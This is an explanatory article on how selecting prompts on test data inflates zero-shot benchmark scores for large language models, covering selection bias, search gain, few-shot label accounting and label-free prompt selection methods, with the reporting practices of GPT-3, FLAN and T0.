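# Choosing prompts on test data and the inflation of zero-shot scores for large language models

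## What a zero-shot score is and how choosing a prompt can raise it

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Researchers test such a model on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction and a question but no solved examples of the task. Readers take the score as a measure of how well the model can do a task from a description alone.

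A model's accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded. Researchers often try several wordings and report the score of the best one. If they compare the wordings on the same questions used for the reported score, that score tends to overstate how well the chosen wording works on new questions. Part of the increase can be real, because some wordings do work better than others.

### One question, two templates

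Take a benchmark of short passages, each with a yes/no question. One passage states that the library closes at noon on Saturdays. The question is whether a visitor can borrow a book there at three o'clock on a Saturday, and the correct answer is no. A researcher could put this to a model in either of two forms:

- The library closes at noon on Saturdays. Can a visitor borrow a book there at three o'clock on a Saturday? Yes or no?
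- Read the text and decide whether the statement after it is true. Text: the library closes at noon on Saturdays. Statement: a visitor can borrow a book there at three o'clock on a Saturday. Reply yes if it is true and no if it is false.

The prompt template is the fixed wording around the passage and the question, and a program fills its slots with each benchmark item in turn. Usable templates are easy to obtain. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, invited the public to write them and collected 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, about twelve for each. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker new to the task should understand the prompt. One template, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The possible answers are yes, maybe and no.

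Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and distinguished test settings by the number of solved examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt typically held 10 to 100, a one-shot prompt held one, and a zero-shot prompt held none. The model received no further training in any setting. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues also remarked that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", since without an example even a person may not know what form the answer should take.

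Researchers use two sets of labelled examples, which are questions with their correct answers. The validation set is for making choices, such as which template to keep, and the test set is for the final score and ideally nothing else. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers keep the two apart, even when they don't train the model on either, because choosing a prompt can itself bias the final estimate.

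In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that labels used to pick a prompt are part of the data behind the result, and that the same labels could have been used for training instead. By that standard, a test is truly zero-shot only if no labelled example of the task influenced any choice, including the prompt's wording.

### From the model's output to a right or wrong answer

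Scoring an answer requires turning the model's output into a yes or a no. One method, called rank classification, uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible continuation of a text. A program computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the filled-in template and takes the more probable word as the answer. Webson and colleagues used this method without correcting for answer length, although longer answers tend to be at a disadvantage because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

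The other method lets the model write a reply and then searches the text for an answer. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, allowed at most 16 tokens (words or fragments of words) per reply. Their parser searched first for an explicit label, then for a label word, then for a bare digit. If any prompt produced a reply that the parser could not read, they dropped that question for every prompt, so that all prompts were scored on the same questions. This reduced their test on toxic comments in six languages from 3,000 questions to 2,907.

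With both methods, the template can affect the score in ways that have little to do with the skill under test. If the wording makes "yes" the more natural next word, the comparison of probabilities favours yes on every question. If the wording encourages a long explanation, the first 16 tokens may not contain an answer, and a researcher who counts unreadable replies as errors will record a lower score even though the model knows just as much. Some of the gain from searching over prompts probably comes only from removing such obstacles.

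### Selection bias and search gain

Suppose a researcher tries t templates on the same n test questions. Write aⱼ for the true accuracy of template j, meaning the share of correct answers it would produce over an endless supply of questions of the same kind, and sⱼ for its score on the n questions at hand. Let k be the template with the highest score, and let ā be the mean of all the true accuracies, which stands for a typical template. Then

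sₖ − ā = (sₖ − aₖ) + (aₖ − ā)

The selection bias, sₖ − aₖ, is how far the winning template's score exceeds its true accuracy through luck. The search gain, aₖ − ā, is the winner's real improvement over the average template. If ten templates have a mean true accuracy of 68%, and the winner scores 75% with a true accuracy of 72%, the reported score includes three points of selection bias and four points of search gain.

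Of the seven points, three disappear on new questions and four remain, so a company that builds a product on the winning prompt will benefit from the four-point search gain. That gain is still a problem for a zero-shot claim, because finding the prompt took labelled answers. It also distorts a comparison with a rival model whose developers tried only one prompt.

Searching for a better prompt can produce real gains. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared prompts that OpenAI's researchers had tuned by hand for GPT-3 with the publicly contributed prompts of Webson and colleagues, which contributors wrote without regard to any model's performance. On each task, the hand-tuned prompt beat the average contributed prompt for every model and tended to match the best one. None of the models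 was GPT-3, so luck in GPT-3's answers is not a good explanation of the advantage.

Selection bias can occur even when no candidate is better than another. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) imagine a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one does so is 0.18, and the organisers would then announce an accuracy of 90% or more for a method whose true accuracy is 50%. Møllersen and Holsbø stress the difference between the best observed score and the expected score of the best entrant. When the candidates are prompts, a lucky one can also beat a better one, in which case part of the available search gain is lost and the reported score doesn't reveal the loss.

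### How large the selection bias is

The easiest case to calculate is one in which all t prompts have the same true accuracy p. The search gain is then zero, and everything above p is luck. Each score scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and with a few hundred questions the scatter is close to a normal distribution. If the errors of the prompts are independent, the expected value of the best score is

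E[max] ≈ p + cₜ · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where cₜ is the average size of the largest of t draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten prompts and 1.87 for twenty. A common shortcut replaces cₜ with √(2 ln t), but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that this works only for large t: for four candidates it gives 1.67, and the right value is 1.03. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derived an exact binomial counterpart for models that guess at random.

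Take p = 0.70, n = 500 and t = 20. The standard deviation of one score is √(0.21/500), or about 2.05 percentage points, and 1.87 times that is 3.8 points. A researcher who tries twenty equally good prompts should expect to report 73.8% for a model whose accuracy is 70% with every one of them. The same calculation for other sizes, still at 70% accuracy and with independent errors, gives these values in percentage points:

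| Test questions | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The bias depends more on the number of questions than on the number of prompts. With 500 questions, doubling the prompts from ten to twenty adds 0.7 points to the bias, while quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

However, assuming independent errors overstates the inflation. All twenty prompts are tested on the same 500 questions, so if the questions happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together. This shared luck cannot help one prompt beat the others, so picking the highest score does not select for it. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014) encountered the same problem in gene-expression data in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*. They proved that for normally distributed estimates of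 equal true values, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the selection bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the estimates were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, this factor is about 0.63, which reduces the 3.8 points to 2.4.

At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.6 means that one prompt is right and the other wrong on about 17% of the questions, or 84 of the 500. If d is that share, which a researcher can count, the bias for equally good prompts is roughly cₜ · √(d/2n), which again comes to 2.4 points. The shared luck still makes the score uncertain by about 1.6 points either way in this example, but it averages out to zero over many possible sets of questions, so it does not push the score upward.

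In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 questions of varying difficulty and made every candidate prompt equally good, with a true accuracy of about 59.6%. The best score among 10 candidates overstated that accuracy by 3.1 points, the best among 20 by 3.7 and the best among 50 by 4.0. The difficulties they chose imply a correlation of about 0.23 between candidates, and with that value the formula gives similar overstatements of 3.0 points for 10 candidates and 3.6 for 20. They also simulated a contest between two teams with equally good systems, and the team that tried 50 candidates came out ahead of the team that tried three 94% of the time.

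Real prompts differ in true accuracy, which changes how much of the winner's lead is luck and how much is search gain. Hu and Tang calculate the split for true accuracies that are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner's lead over the average score is then cₜ · √(σ² + e²) on average, where e is the standard deviation of the noise that prompts do not share, about 1.3 points in the example with a correlation of 0.6. A share σ²/(σ² + e²) of that lead is search gain. If the true accuracies of twenty prompts have a standard deviation of two points, the winner leads by about 4.5 points, and roughly 70% of the lead is search gain. If the standard deviation is five points, the lead is 9.6 points and 94% of it is search gain. Under these assumptions, the selection bias is at most 2.4 points, and it is that large only when all the prompts have the same true accuracy. When the wording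 makes a large difference and the test is long, most of the rise from picking the best prompt is real.

Inflation can be much larger when prompts are selected on few questions. Hu and Tang ran loops in which Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh questions when the loop selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it selected on 256. Because the loops reused the same questions in every round, these figures do not test the formula for a single choice among t prompts. In a separate analysis that comes closer to a single choice, Hu and Tang picked the best candidate of each round on one part of the data and measured its lead again on another part. When they used 16 questions for picking, between 1% and 51%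 of the lead remained, depending on the model and task.

The gain that luck alone would produce can be estimated from a finished set of results. Marchenko and Somov compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must judge toxic or harmless. They redrew the test questions at random 4,000 times, using the same draw for every prompt to preserve the correlations between the prompts' scores. In each draw, they subtracted each prompt's gain on the actual test from its gain in the draw, which left only noise, and recorded the largest remainder. Chance alone gave the best of 36 prompts an average gain of 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 points that the best prompt gained on the actual test. On MultiNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt gained more than expected from chance.

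The 2.7 points should not be applied to an ordinary zero-shot score, because Marchenko and Somov grouped comments by the identity they mention and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group. Worst-group accuracy is noisier than accuracy on the whole test, and they estimate that chance raises it about three times as much for the best prompt. The resampling method works for either measure.

### What the remedies remove

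Held-out prompt selection means choosing the prompt on one set of labelled questions, the validation set, and scoring it on another, the test set. Luck on the validation questions does not carry over to the test questions, so this removes the selection bias from the score but keeps the search gain. Zhang and colleagues split the data repeatedly and average the results, so that the score depends less on any one split. Holding questions back makes the estimate less precise. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A score obtained this way is still not zero-shot in the strict sense, because choosing the prompt required labels.

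Webson and colleagues reported the median score over all their prompts for a dataset, together with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores. Because they did not select the best-scoring prompt, lucky selection could not inflate the result, but the result also left out any real gain from searching for a better prompt. The median can therefore be lower than the score a careful user would get from the model, and it depends on which prompts are in the pool.

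A researcher can also keep the test zero-shot by choosing a prompt without looking at any correct answers, for instance by comparing how confidently the model answers under each prompt. If confidence rises with accuracy, this method achieves part of the gain from searching over prompts, with little risk that lucky matches with the answer key inflate the chosen prompt's score.

| What the researcher reports | Selection bias | Search gain | Zero-shot in the strict sense |
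|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt in hindsight, on the test set | stays | stays | no |
| Held-out prompt selection | gone | stays | no |
| Mean or median over prompts | gone | gone | yes |
| Prompt selected without labels | gone or nearly gone | some of it, if the signal tracks accuracy | yes |

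## True few-shot learning and the attempt to choose prompts without extra labels

Choosing a prompt on a validation set keeps the gain from searching over prompts, but it requires labels that a zero-shot researcher is not supposed to have. Perez and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains when a researcher has only a handful of labels. Others then tried to get the gain without labels, and recovered anywhere from almost none to nearly all of it.

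### Three settings that share a name

Researchers had been using the phrase "few-shot learning" for three different situations. Perez and colleagues gave each a name:

- **Multi-distribution few-shot learning.** The researcher has labelled data from many other tasks and uses it to decide how a model should learn a new task from a few examples.
- **Tuned few-shot learning.** The researcher has a few examples of the new task to train on or put in the prompt, plus a large validation set from the same task for trying out wordings and settings.
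- **True few-shot learning.** The few examples are all the labelled data there is, and every choice has to rest on them.

They placed GPT-3 in the tuned setting because Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve its validation accuracy. They objected that the validation labels were not being counted. A researcher with 32 training examples and a validation set of 500 has 532 labels, and could train an ordinary supervised model on all of them. That model is the fair comparison for the tuned system. The tuned system may still perform better, but calling it "32-shot" leaves out the 500 validation labels used to tune it.

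Some researchers claimed to have chosen their settings without a validation set. Perez and colleagues doubted this because the training methods were so elaborate that their designers had probably looked at validation scores while developing them.

Choosing prompts on test data would matter little if a few labeled examples from outside the test set were enough to find a good prompt. A researcher could then choose a prompt using only those examples and get nearly the same score.

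### Choosing a prompt with five labelled examples

Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of choosing a prompt. Both score each prompt by its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a higher probability gives a lower loss. Counting correct answers would be too coarse, because with five examples many prompts would tie.

Cross-validation scores a prompt by hiding one example at a time. The researcher puts four of the five solved examples in the prompt, asks the model the fifth question and records the loss on the correct answer. The researcher repeats this until each example has been hidden once, averages the five losses to get the prompt's score, and chooses the prompt with the lowest score.

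Minimum description length uses the same examples one after another. The model predicts the first answer with no solved examples, the second with one, and so on up to the fifth with four. The score is the average loss over all five predictions. The name comes from data compression. With logarithms to base 2, −log p is the number of bits needed to send an answer to someone who has the same model and questions. A prompt that helps the model predict the answers makes the whole message shorter.

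If the model gives the five correct answers probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the losses are 2, 1, 1, 0.32 and 0.32 bits. Description length averages all five to get 0.93, while cross-validation uses only the last, 0.32, because the model saw four solved examples only for that prediction.

The order of examples in a prompt also affects the answers, so Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five examples, with each example last in 24 of them. They added one test question to the end of each order, so 120 runs of the model gave both scores as well as the prompt's accuracy on 120 test questions.

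The main benchmark was LAMA, which tests knowledge of facts such as Dante's birthplace. It covers 41 relations, such as "born in" and "created by", with about 12 prompts per relation and at most 16. One prompt per relation was written by hand, and the others were paraphrases or phrases that earlier researchers had mined from Wikipedia. The nine models ranged from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-3, with 175 billion.

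### How far the chosen prompts fell short

On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt in hindsight. They beat the average prompt but closed only 20–40% of the gap between it and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. A small model with its best prompt in hindsight often outscored a larger model whose prompt was chosen using the five examples, so how the prompts were chosen could reverse a comparison between models.

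Choosing prompts by cross-validation was also risky. For most model sizes, it had only about a 56% chance of picking a better-than-average prompt. In roughly 27% of cases it led to a loss of about 13%, and for the largest model it led to a loss of 40% in one case out of twenty.

Part of the 5 to 7 points is selection bias, because Perez and colleagues picked the best prompt for each relation on the same 120 test questions they used to score it. If twelve prompts were equally good, with a true accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the top scorer would lead by about 4.7 points by luck alone. The LAMA prompts differed widely in quality, so luck must have contributed less than that, but the chosen prompts still lost less real accuracy than the comparison suggests. The 21% is also a harsh measure, because the prompt that scores highest on 120 questions may not have the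 highest true accuracy.

Perez and colleagues tried several ways to improve the choice:

- Raising the number of labelled examples from 5 to as many as 40 produced no consistent improvement. They ran this test on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.
- Spending more computation on the same examples soon stopped helping.
- A cautious rule that penalised prompts with erratic losses beat the average prompt 51% of the time on the largest model, against 50% without the penalty.

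Results were similar on three classification tasks. In RTE and CommitmentBank (CB), the model judges whether one text supports another. In Word-in-Context (WiC), it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. Even with only three or four candidate prompts, the chosen prompt was almost always worse on average than the best one in hindsight. On CB, the chance that cross-validation chose a better prompt than the average one ranged from 1% to 83%, depending on the model.

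The last test concerned training settings instead of prompts. ADAPET is a method for fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on a particular task. Its designers had used validation data to decide when to stop training and what fraction of words to mask. Perez and colleagues instead used 32 labelled examples to choose among 16 combinations of these settings, and performance fell by 2–10% across the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. The average score was 73.0 with cross-validation and 73.4 with description length. A random choice would have given 73.9, and the best combination in hindsight gave 77.2. ADAPET's published average of 77.3 had put it ahead of two earlier methods at 76.8 and 74.1, but with settings chosen from 32 examples it dropped below both. A follow-up on the WiC task suggested that cross-validation needed two to three thousand examples to choose better-than-average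 settings.

### From few-shot tests to zero-shot claims

Every LAMA prompt in this few-shot study contained solved examples, so the 5 to 7 points do not measure the inflation of any zero-shot score. But the argument about labels applies even more strongly to zero-shot evaluation, because if five labelled examples cannot reliably identify the best prompt, a researcher with none has even less information for choosing one.

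Perez and colleagues gave the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them with short texts and had high zero-shot accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet. They noticed from the published code that its developers had tuned the texts and category names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. The developers put the gain from tuning the prompts at 5%. Selection bias could contribute little with so many images, so nearly all of that 5% was probably search gain, a real improvement in accuracy. But a user facing a new task without labels could not have found those texts in the same way.

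Perez and colleagues also count informal trial and error as supervision. A researcher who reads a few outputs, decides they look wrong and rewords the prompt is relying on human judgment, even without writing down any labels.

Researchers who reuse a published prompt can end up using labels indirectly. On LAMA, prompts chosen by test accuracy for one model also worked fairly well on models of similar size, so anyone who copies such a prompt gets part of the accuracy gained by choosing it on test data. Perez and colleagues therefore advised against reusing settings tuned on the same benchmark. They also asked researchers to list every prompt they had considered, to include validation examples when reporting how many examples they used, and to run the final test only once if possible. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which introduced T0, soon applied the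 same standard to its zero-shot tests.

### Schick and Schütze's reply

Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze had developed one of the methods that ADAPET built on. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, accepted that nobody can reliably pick the best prompt from a few examples, and argued that nobody needs to. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), uses all the prompts at once:

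1. A person writes several prompts for the task, each with a blank to fill in, and a word for each possible answer.
2. For each prompt, a program fine-tunes a separate copy of a language model on the few labelled examples.
3. The copies jointly label a larger set of unlabelled texts.
4. A final classifier learns from those machine-made labels.

They tested PET on news topics, restaurant and shop reviews, and questions from an internet forum, with 10 or 100 labelled examples, 1,000 unlabelled ones and 23 prompts per task. PET consistently beat even the best single prompt, and it did about as well with four prompts as with all 23. Adding as many as 20 prompts made of random words to a set of three good ones barely changed the result.

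The comparison with the best single prompt somewhat favours PET. Even when Schick and Schütze gave it only one prompt, PET scored well above the average model trained on a single prompt. Learning from the unlabelled texts evidently helps by itself, so PET's lead over the best prompt does not come only from combining prompts. But the unlabelled texts need not be real, since accuracy nearly always stayed within one point when another language model generated them.

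Prompts that phrased the task as a question did best on average, followed by short phrases, then bare punctuation, then no prompt text. This order was the same for every task and training-set size, and with few exceptions for other models. A person can therefore make a better-than-average choice on a new task, without any labels from it, by phrasing the task as a question.

Schick and Schütze then tested PET on *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark designed for the true few-shot setting. It has 11 practical classification tasks, such as spotting complaints on Twitter or reports of drug side effects. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no validation set, and the test answers are secret, so tuning was impossible. PET averaged 69.6, against 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans, and came close to the human score on 7 of the 11 tasks. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper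 than In-Context Learning* (2022) later reported 75.8 with another fine-tuning method and RAFT's standard prompts, the first result above the human baseline.

These results counter the pessimistic reading of Perez and colleagues, on which good performance from a few examples depends on hidden tuning, but they do not counter the bookkeeping argument. Schick and Schütze chose question prompts, four per task, and most of their training settings after experiments on three other labeled datasets. Perez and colleagues would class that as multi-distribution few-shot learning. It is a much milder use of labels than tuning on the test task, and closer to what an experienced practitioner does. PET also trains the model, so its results cannot show how well an unchanged model follows an instruction, which is what a zero-shot score is meant to measure.

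### Mutual information

For an unchanged model with no labels at all, the only evidence is the model's own behaviour. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, proposed to choose the template whose answers carry the most information about the questions. Write P(Y|xᵢ) for the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers to question xᵢ, and H for entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two possible answers, H is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if it is split evenly. The mutual information over N questions is

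I = H( (1/N) Σ P(Y|xᵢ) ) − (1/N) Σ H( P(Y|xᵢ) )

The first term is high when the answers across all questions are not biased towards one option. The second term is low when the model is confident about each question.

Three templates for a yes/no task illustrate the calculation. With the first, the model gives yes a 90% probability on half the questions and no a 90% probability on the other half. The average prediction is evenly split, so the first term is 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. With the second template, the model gives yes a 90% probability on every question, so both terms are 0.47 bits and the mutual information is zero. With the third, the model gives yes and no equal probability on every question, so both terms are 1 bit and the mutual information is again zero. The method picks the first template and rightly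 rejects the second, which produces the same answer every time, and the third, which produces no clear answer.

The formula does not use the correct answers, so the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits if the model reversed every yes and no under the first template. The method works only if confident answers tend to be right. Sorensen and colleagues expected this of large models, citing evidence that a model trained for about one pass over its data is right roughly as often as its confidence implies.

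They tested the idea on eight datasets, with 20 templates and 500 questions for each. On the largest GPT-3 model, the chosen template closed 90% of the gap between average and best accuracy, and on three of the eight datasets it was the best one. Smaller models did much worse:

| Model | Share of the average-to-best gap closed |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 90% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 64% |
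| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 11% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 8% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 37% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 21% |

The 90% is therefore the top of a wide range. The method generally works better on larger models, but not consistently, as the two models of about 6 billion parameters show. On some tasks hardly any template did better than guessing, so there was little to choose from. Even on the largest model, the correlation between mutual information and accuracy varied a great deal by task. It was 0.92 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.33 on Word-in-Context. On Word-in-Context and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, the method would have picked a much worse template if the one it chose had not been available.

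Sorensen and colleagues also compared choosing templates by mutual information with choosing them by accuracy on a few labelled examples. On the largest model, mutual information gave the better template on all eight datasets when there were very few examples. With more examples, choosing by accuracy often matched and then overtook it. The result with very few examples fits the finding of Perez and colleagues that a handful of labels is a poor guide to the best prompt.

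The test was not quite zero-shot by the strictest standard, because some templates included a solved example. The recommended procedure also starts by trying each template on a couple of questions to see whether the output looks roughly as expected, and Perez and colleagues count this kind of check as supervision.

### Perplexity and voting

Another approach chooses a prompt by its wording, without using the correct answers. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a model handles a task best when the filled-in prompt resembles text from its training. Their method, Perplection, estimates this resemblance with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplection fills each template with every possible answer word in turn, averages the perplexities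 and uses the template with the lowest average.

In a pilot study on Chinese product reviews, a template meaning "very pleased" or "not pleased" had a perplexity of 14 and reached 73% accuracy. A template with "good" in place of "pleased" had a perplexity of 18 and reached 56%. A deliberately absurd template about yellow or green black had a perplexity of 29 and reached 50%, no better than guessing.

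In the main experiments, on eight Chinese datasets and two models, Perplection beat a random choice among hand-written templates in 15 of 16 comparisons. With machine-generated templates, which differed little from one another, it did so in 11 of 16. But on four sentiment datasets with seven templates each, it picked the best template only about 10% of the time, less than the 14% expected by chance, and the second best about 60% of the time. Perplexity tends to be lower for longer texts, so the templates must be similar in length.

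Voting uses the majority answer across prompts in place of the correct label. In *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022) first discarded the prompts under which the model was least confident. For each question, they then averaged the log-probabilities of each answer over the remaining prompts and took the highest-scoring answer as a provisional label. They selected the prompt whose answers agreed with these labels most often. The reasoning is that different prompts make partly different mistakes, which cancel out in the average.

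Liao and colleagues illustrated the method with nine RTE prompts for T0. In the table, P stands for the given text and H for the statement to be judged:

| Prompt, shortened | Accuracy on a small labelled set | Agreement with the vote | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given P, is it guaranteed true that H? | 87.9% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| Suppose P. Can we infer that H? | 87.9% | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| P. Question: H. True or false? | 84.8% | 94.6% | 82.3% |
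| P. Question: does this imply that H? | 90.9% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| Given P, should we assume that H is true? | 90.9% | 94.2% | 82.0% |
| Given that P, does it follow that H? | 90.9% | 82.0% | 73.3% |
| P. Based on the previous passage, is it true that H? | 90.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| P. Are we justified in saying that H? | 84.8% | 86.6% | 75.8% |
| Given that P, it must therefore be true that H? | 90.9% | 94.6% | 82.3% |

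The prompt with the highest agreement was also the most accurate, at 86.3% against an average of 80.9%, and the two prompts with the lowest agreement were the least accurate. The small labelled set barely helped. Five prompts tied for first place on it, with test accuracies from 73.3% to 86.3%, and choosing among them at random would give 81.2% on average. Liao and colleagues say this set had 16 examples, but its reported scores are all multiples of 1/33, which 16 examples cannot produce. The set was probably about twice as large, which makes its poor performance slightly more surprising.

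RTE was a favourable case for voting. Over 11 tasks, voting beat the average prompt by 1.6 and 1.8 points for two smaller versions of T0. Voting depends on most of the prompts being sound. When Liao and colleagues replaced up to half of the prompts with deliberately poor ones, voting still beat the average prompt by 2.3 to 4.1 points. When they replaced 80%, the gain shrank to 0.5 points because the majority was often wrong.

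### How the label-free methods compare

Each of these tests used its own datasets, prompts and models. In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the main methods in a zero-shot setting on the same 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each dataset and ten models of 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. They report most results for OPT 2.7B because the other models behaved similarly. They measured performance with macro F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.

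No method was best everywhere. The best existing one on average was a relative of mutual information that measures only how evenly the model's answers are spread over the options. It reached an F1 of 0.597, or 88% of the 0.680 achieved by the best prompt in hindsight. That 88% can't be compared with the 90% of Sorensen and colleagues, which is a share of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. If the average prompt had scored 0.50, for example, an F1 of 0.597 would have closed only 54% of that gap.

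Yang and colleagues tested a method similar to Perplection that uses perplexity to pick one prompt for a whole dataset, and its picks did worse than the average prompt. Their prompts varied more in form than those of Lu and colleagues, with the question at the start, in the middle or at the end, and they suspect that this variety hurt the method. Lu and colleagues had kept their templates short, similar in length and always in the same position, so perplexity may be useful only for comparing prompts of one type.

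Yang and colleagues raised the ratio from 88% to 95% by combining features of the existing methods, and then to 97% by correcting for biased answers. The correction, which requires no labels, divides the probability of each answer by its average probability over all questions, so that a prompt under which "yes" is always likely no longer produces too many yeses. It also improved more than half of the prompts on every dataset and raised the best prompt's F1 from 0.680 to 0.698. Much of the apparent difference in quality between prompts is therefore a bias towards certain answers, which a researcher can remove without choosing a prompt.

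The 95% and 97% figures also benefit from hindsight. Yang and colleagues used the labels to compare many variants on the same 13 datasets, and these figures are for the variants that did best. Liao and colleagues likewise recommend the version of voting that had the highest average of three on their 11 test tasks. A researcher with no labels could not have run either comparison. The effect is probably small, since there were far fewer variants than prompts and Yang and colleagues' ranking held up across models, but testing the winning variants on new tasks would be fairer.

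Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) report a much weaker result in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*. They trained a small program to predict a model's accuracy on a new task from the distribution of its confidence scores, using other tasks with known answers as training data. The predictions were often good, about as close on average as testing on 40 labelled examples. Yet when Fu and colleagues used them to choose prompts, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and task collection. Its gain over the average prompt was 15.6% of the gain from the best prompt in hindsight.

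That figure is on the same scale as the 90% that Sorensen and colleagues reported, but the tests differed in several ways. Fu and colleagues used few-shot prompts that differed mainly in their solved examples, and models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, a range in which mutual information was also erratic. A prediction that is off by a few points is good enough to judge whether a model can do a task at all, but it helps little in ranking prompts whose scores are only a few points apart.

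All these figures come from models released by 2023, and the best come from one model, the largest GPT-3. A more recent method, presented in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025), replaces the tested model's probabilities with the verdicts of a second language model, which acts as a judge and compares prompts in pairs. Since every comparison costs money, an algorithm selects the pairs whose outcome would be most informative. It also drops weak prompts and creates new ones by altering the leaders. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MS MARCO, a set of search engine questions, the method found stronger prompts than other label-free methods did. If the judge can solve the task itself, its verdicts amount to noisy labels, so the chosen prompt's score partly reflects the judge's knowledge as well as the tested model's ability.

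## How GPT-3, FLAN and T0 reported their zero-shot results

In 2020 and 2021, before most of these label-free methods existed, three teams published zero-shot scores for large models on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Each team followed a different rule for turning many possible prompts into a published number:

- Brown and colleagues gave the score of one prompt per dataset for GPT-3.
- Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models are Zero-Shot Learners*, gave two scores per dataset for Google's FLAN. One was the mean over up to ten templates. The other was the test score of the template that did best on a development set, which is another name for a validation set.
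- Webson and colleagues refused to choose among prompts for T0 and gave the median and interquartile range over all of them.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. FLAN and T0 also went through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, and were then tested on types of task left out of that training. FLAN has 137 billion parameters and T0 has 11 billion. All three models were tested on the inference benchmarks RTE and CB, among others, so their papers show how much a published comparison can depend on the reporting rule.

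### What the GPT-3 paper says about choosing prompts

Brown and colleagues give no rule for choosing the wording of a prompt in their description of the evaluation, but they describe two other choices they made using labelled development data. One was the number of solved examples in a few-shot prompt, which does not affect zero-shot scores. Where a dataset had separate development and test sets, they tried a few numbers on the development set and ran the best one on the test set.

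The other choice does affect them. For most multiple-choice datasets, the team compared the probability per token of each possible answer. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, three sets of school-level questions, they got better development scores by ranking the answers by

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the answer after "Answer:" with no question before it. Dividing by it removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. Labels therefore influenced the zero-shot scores on these datasets, such as 57.6% on OpenBookQA. Where the final score came from separate test questions, this influence is a search gain without selection bias.

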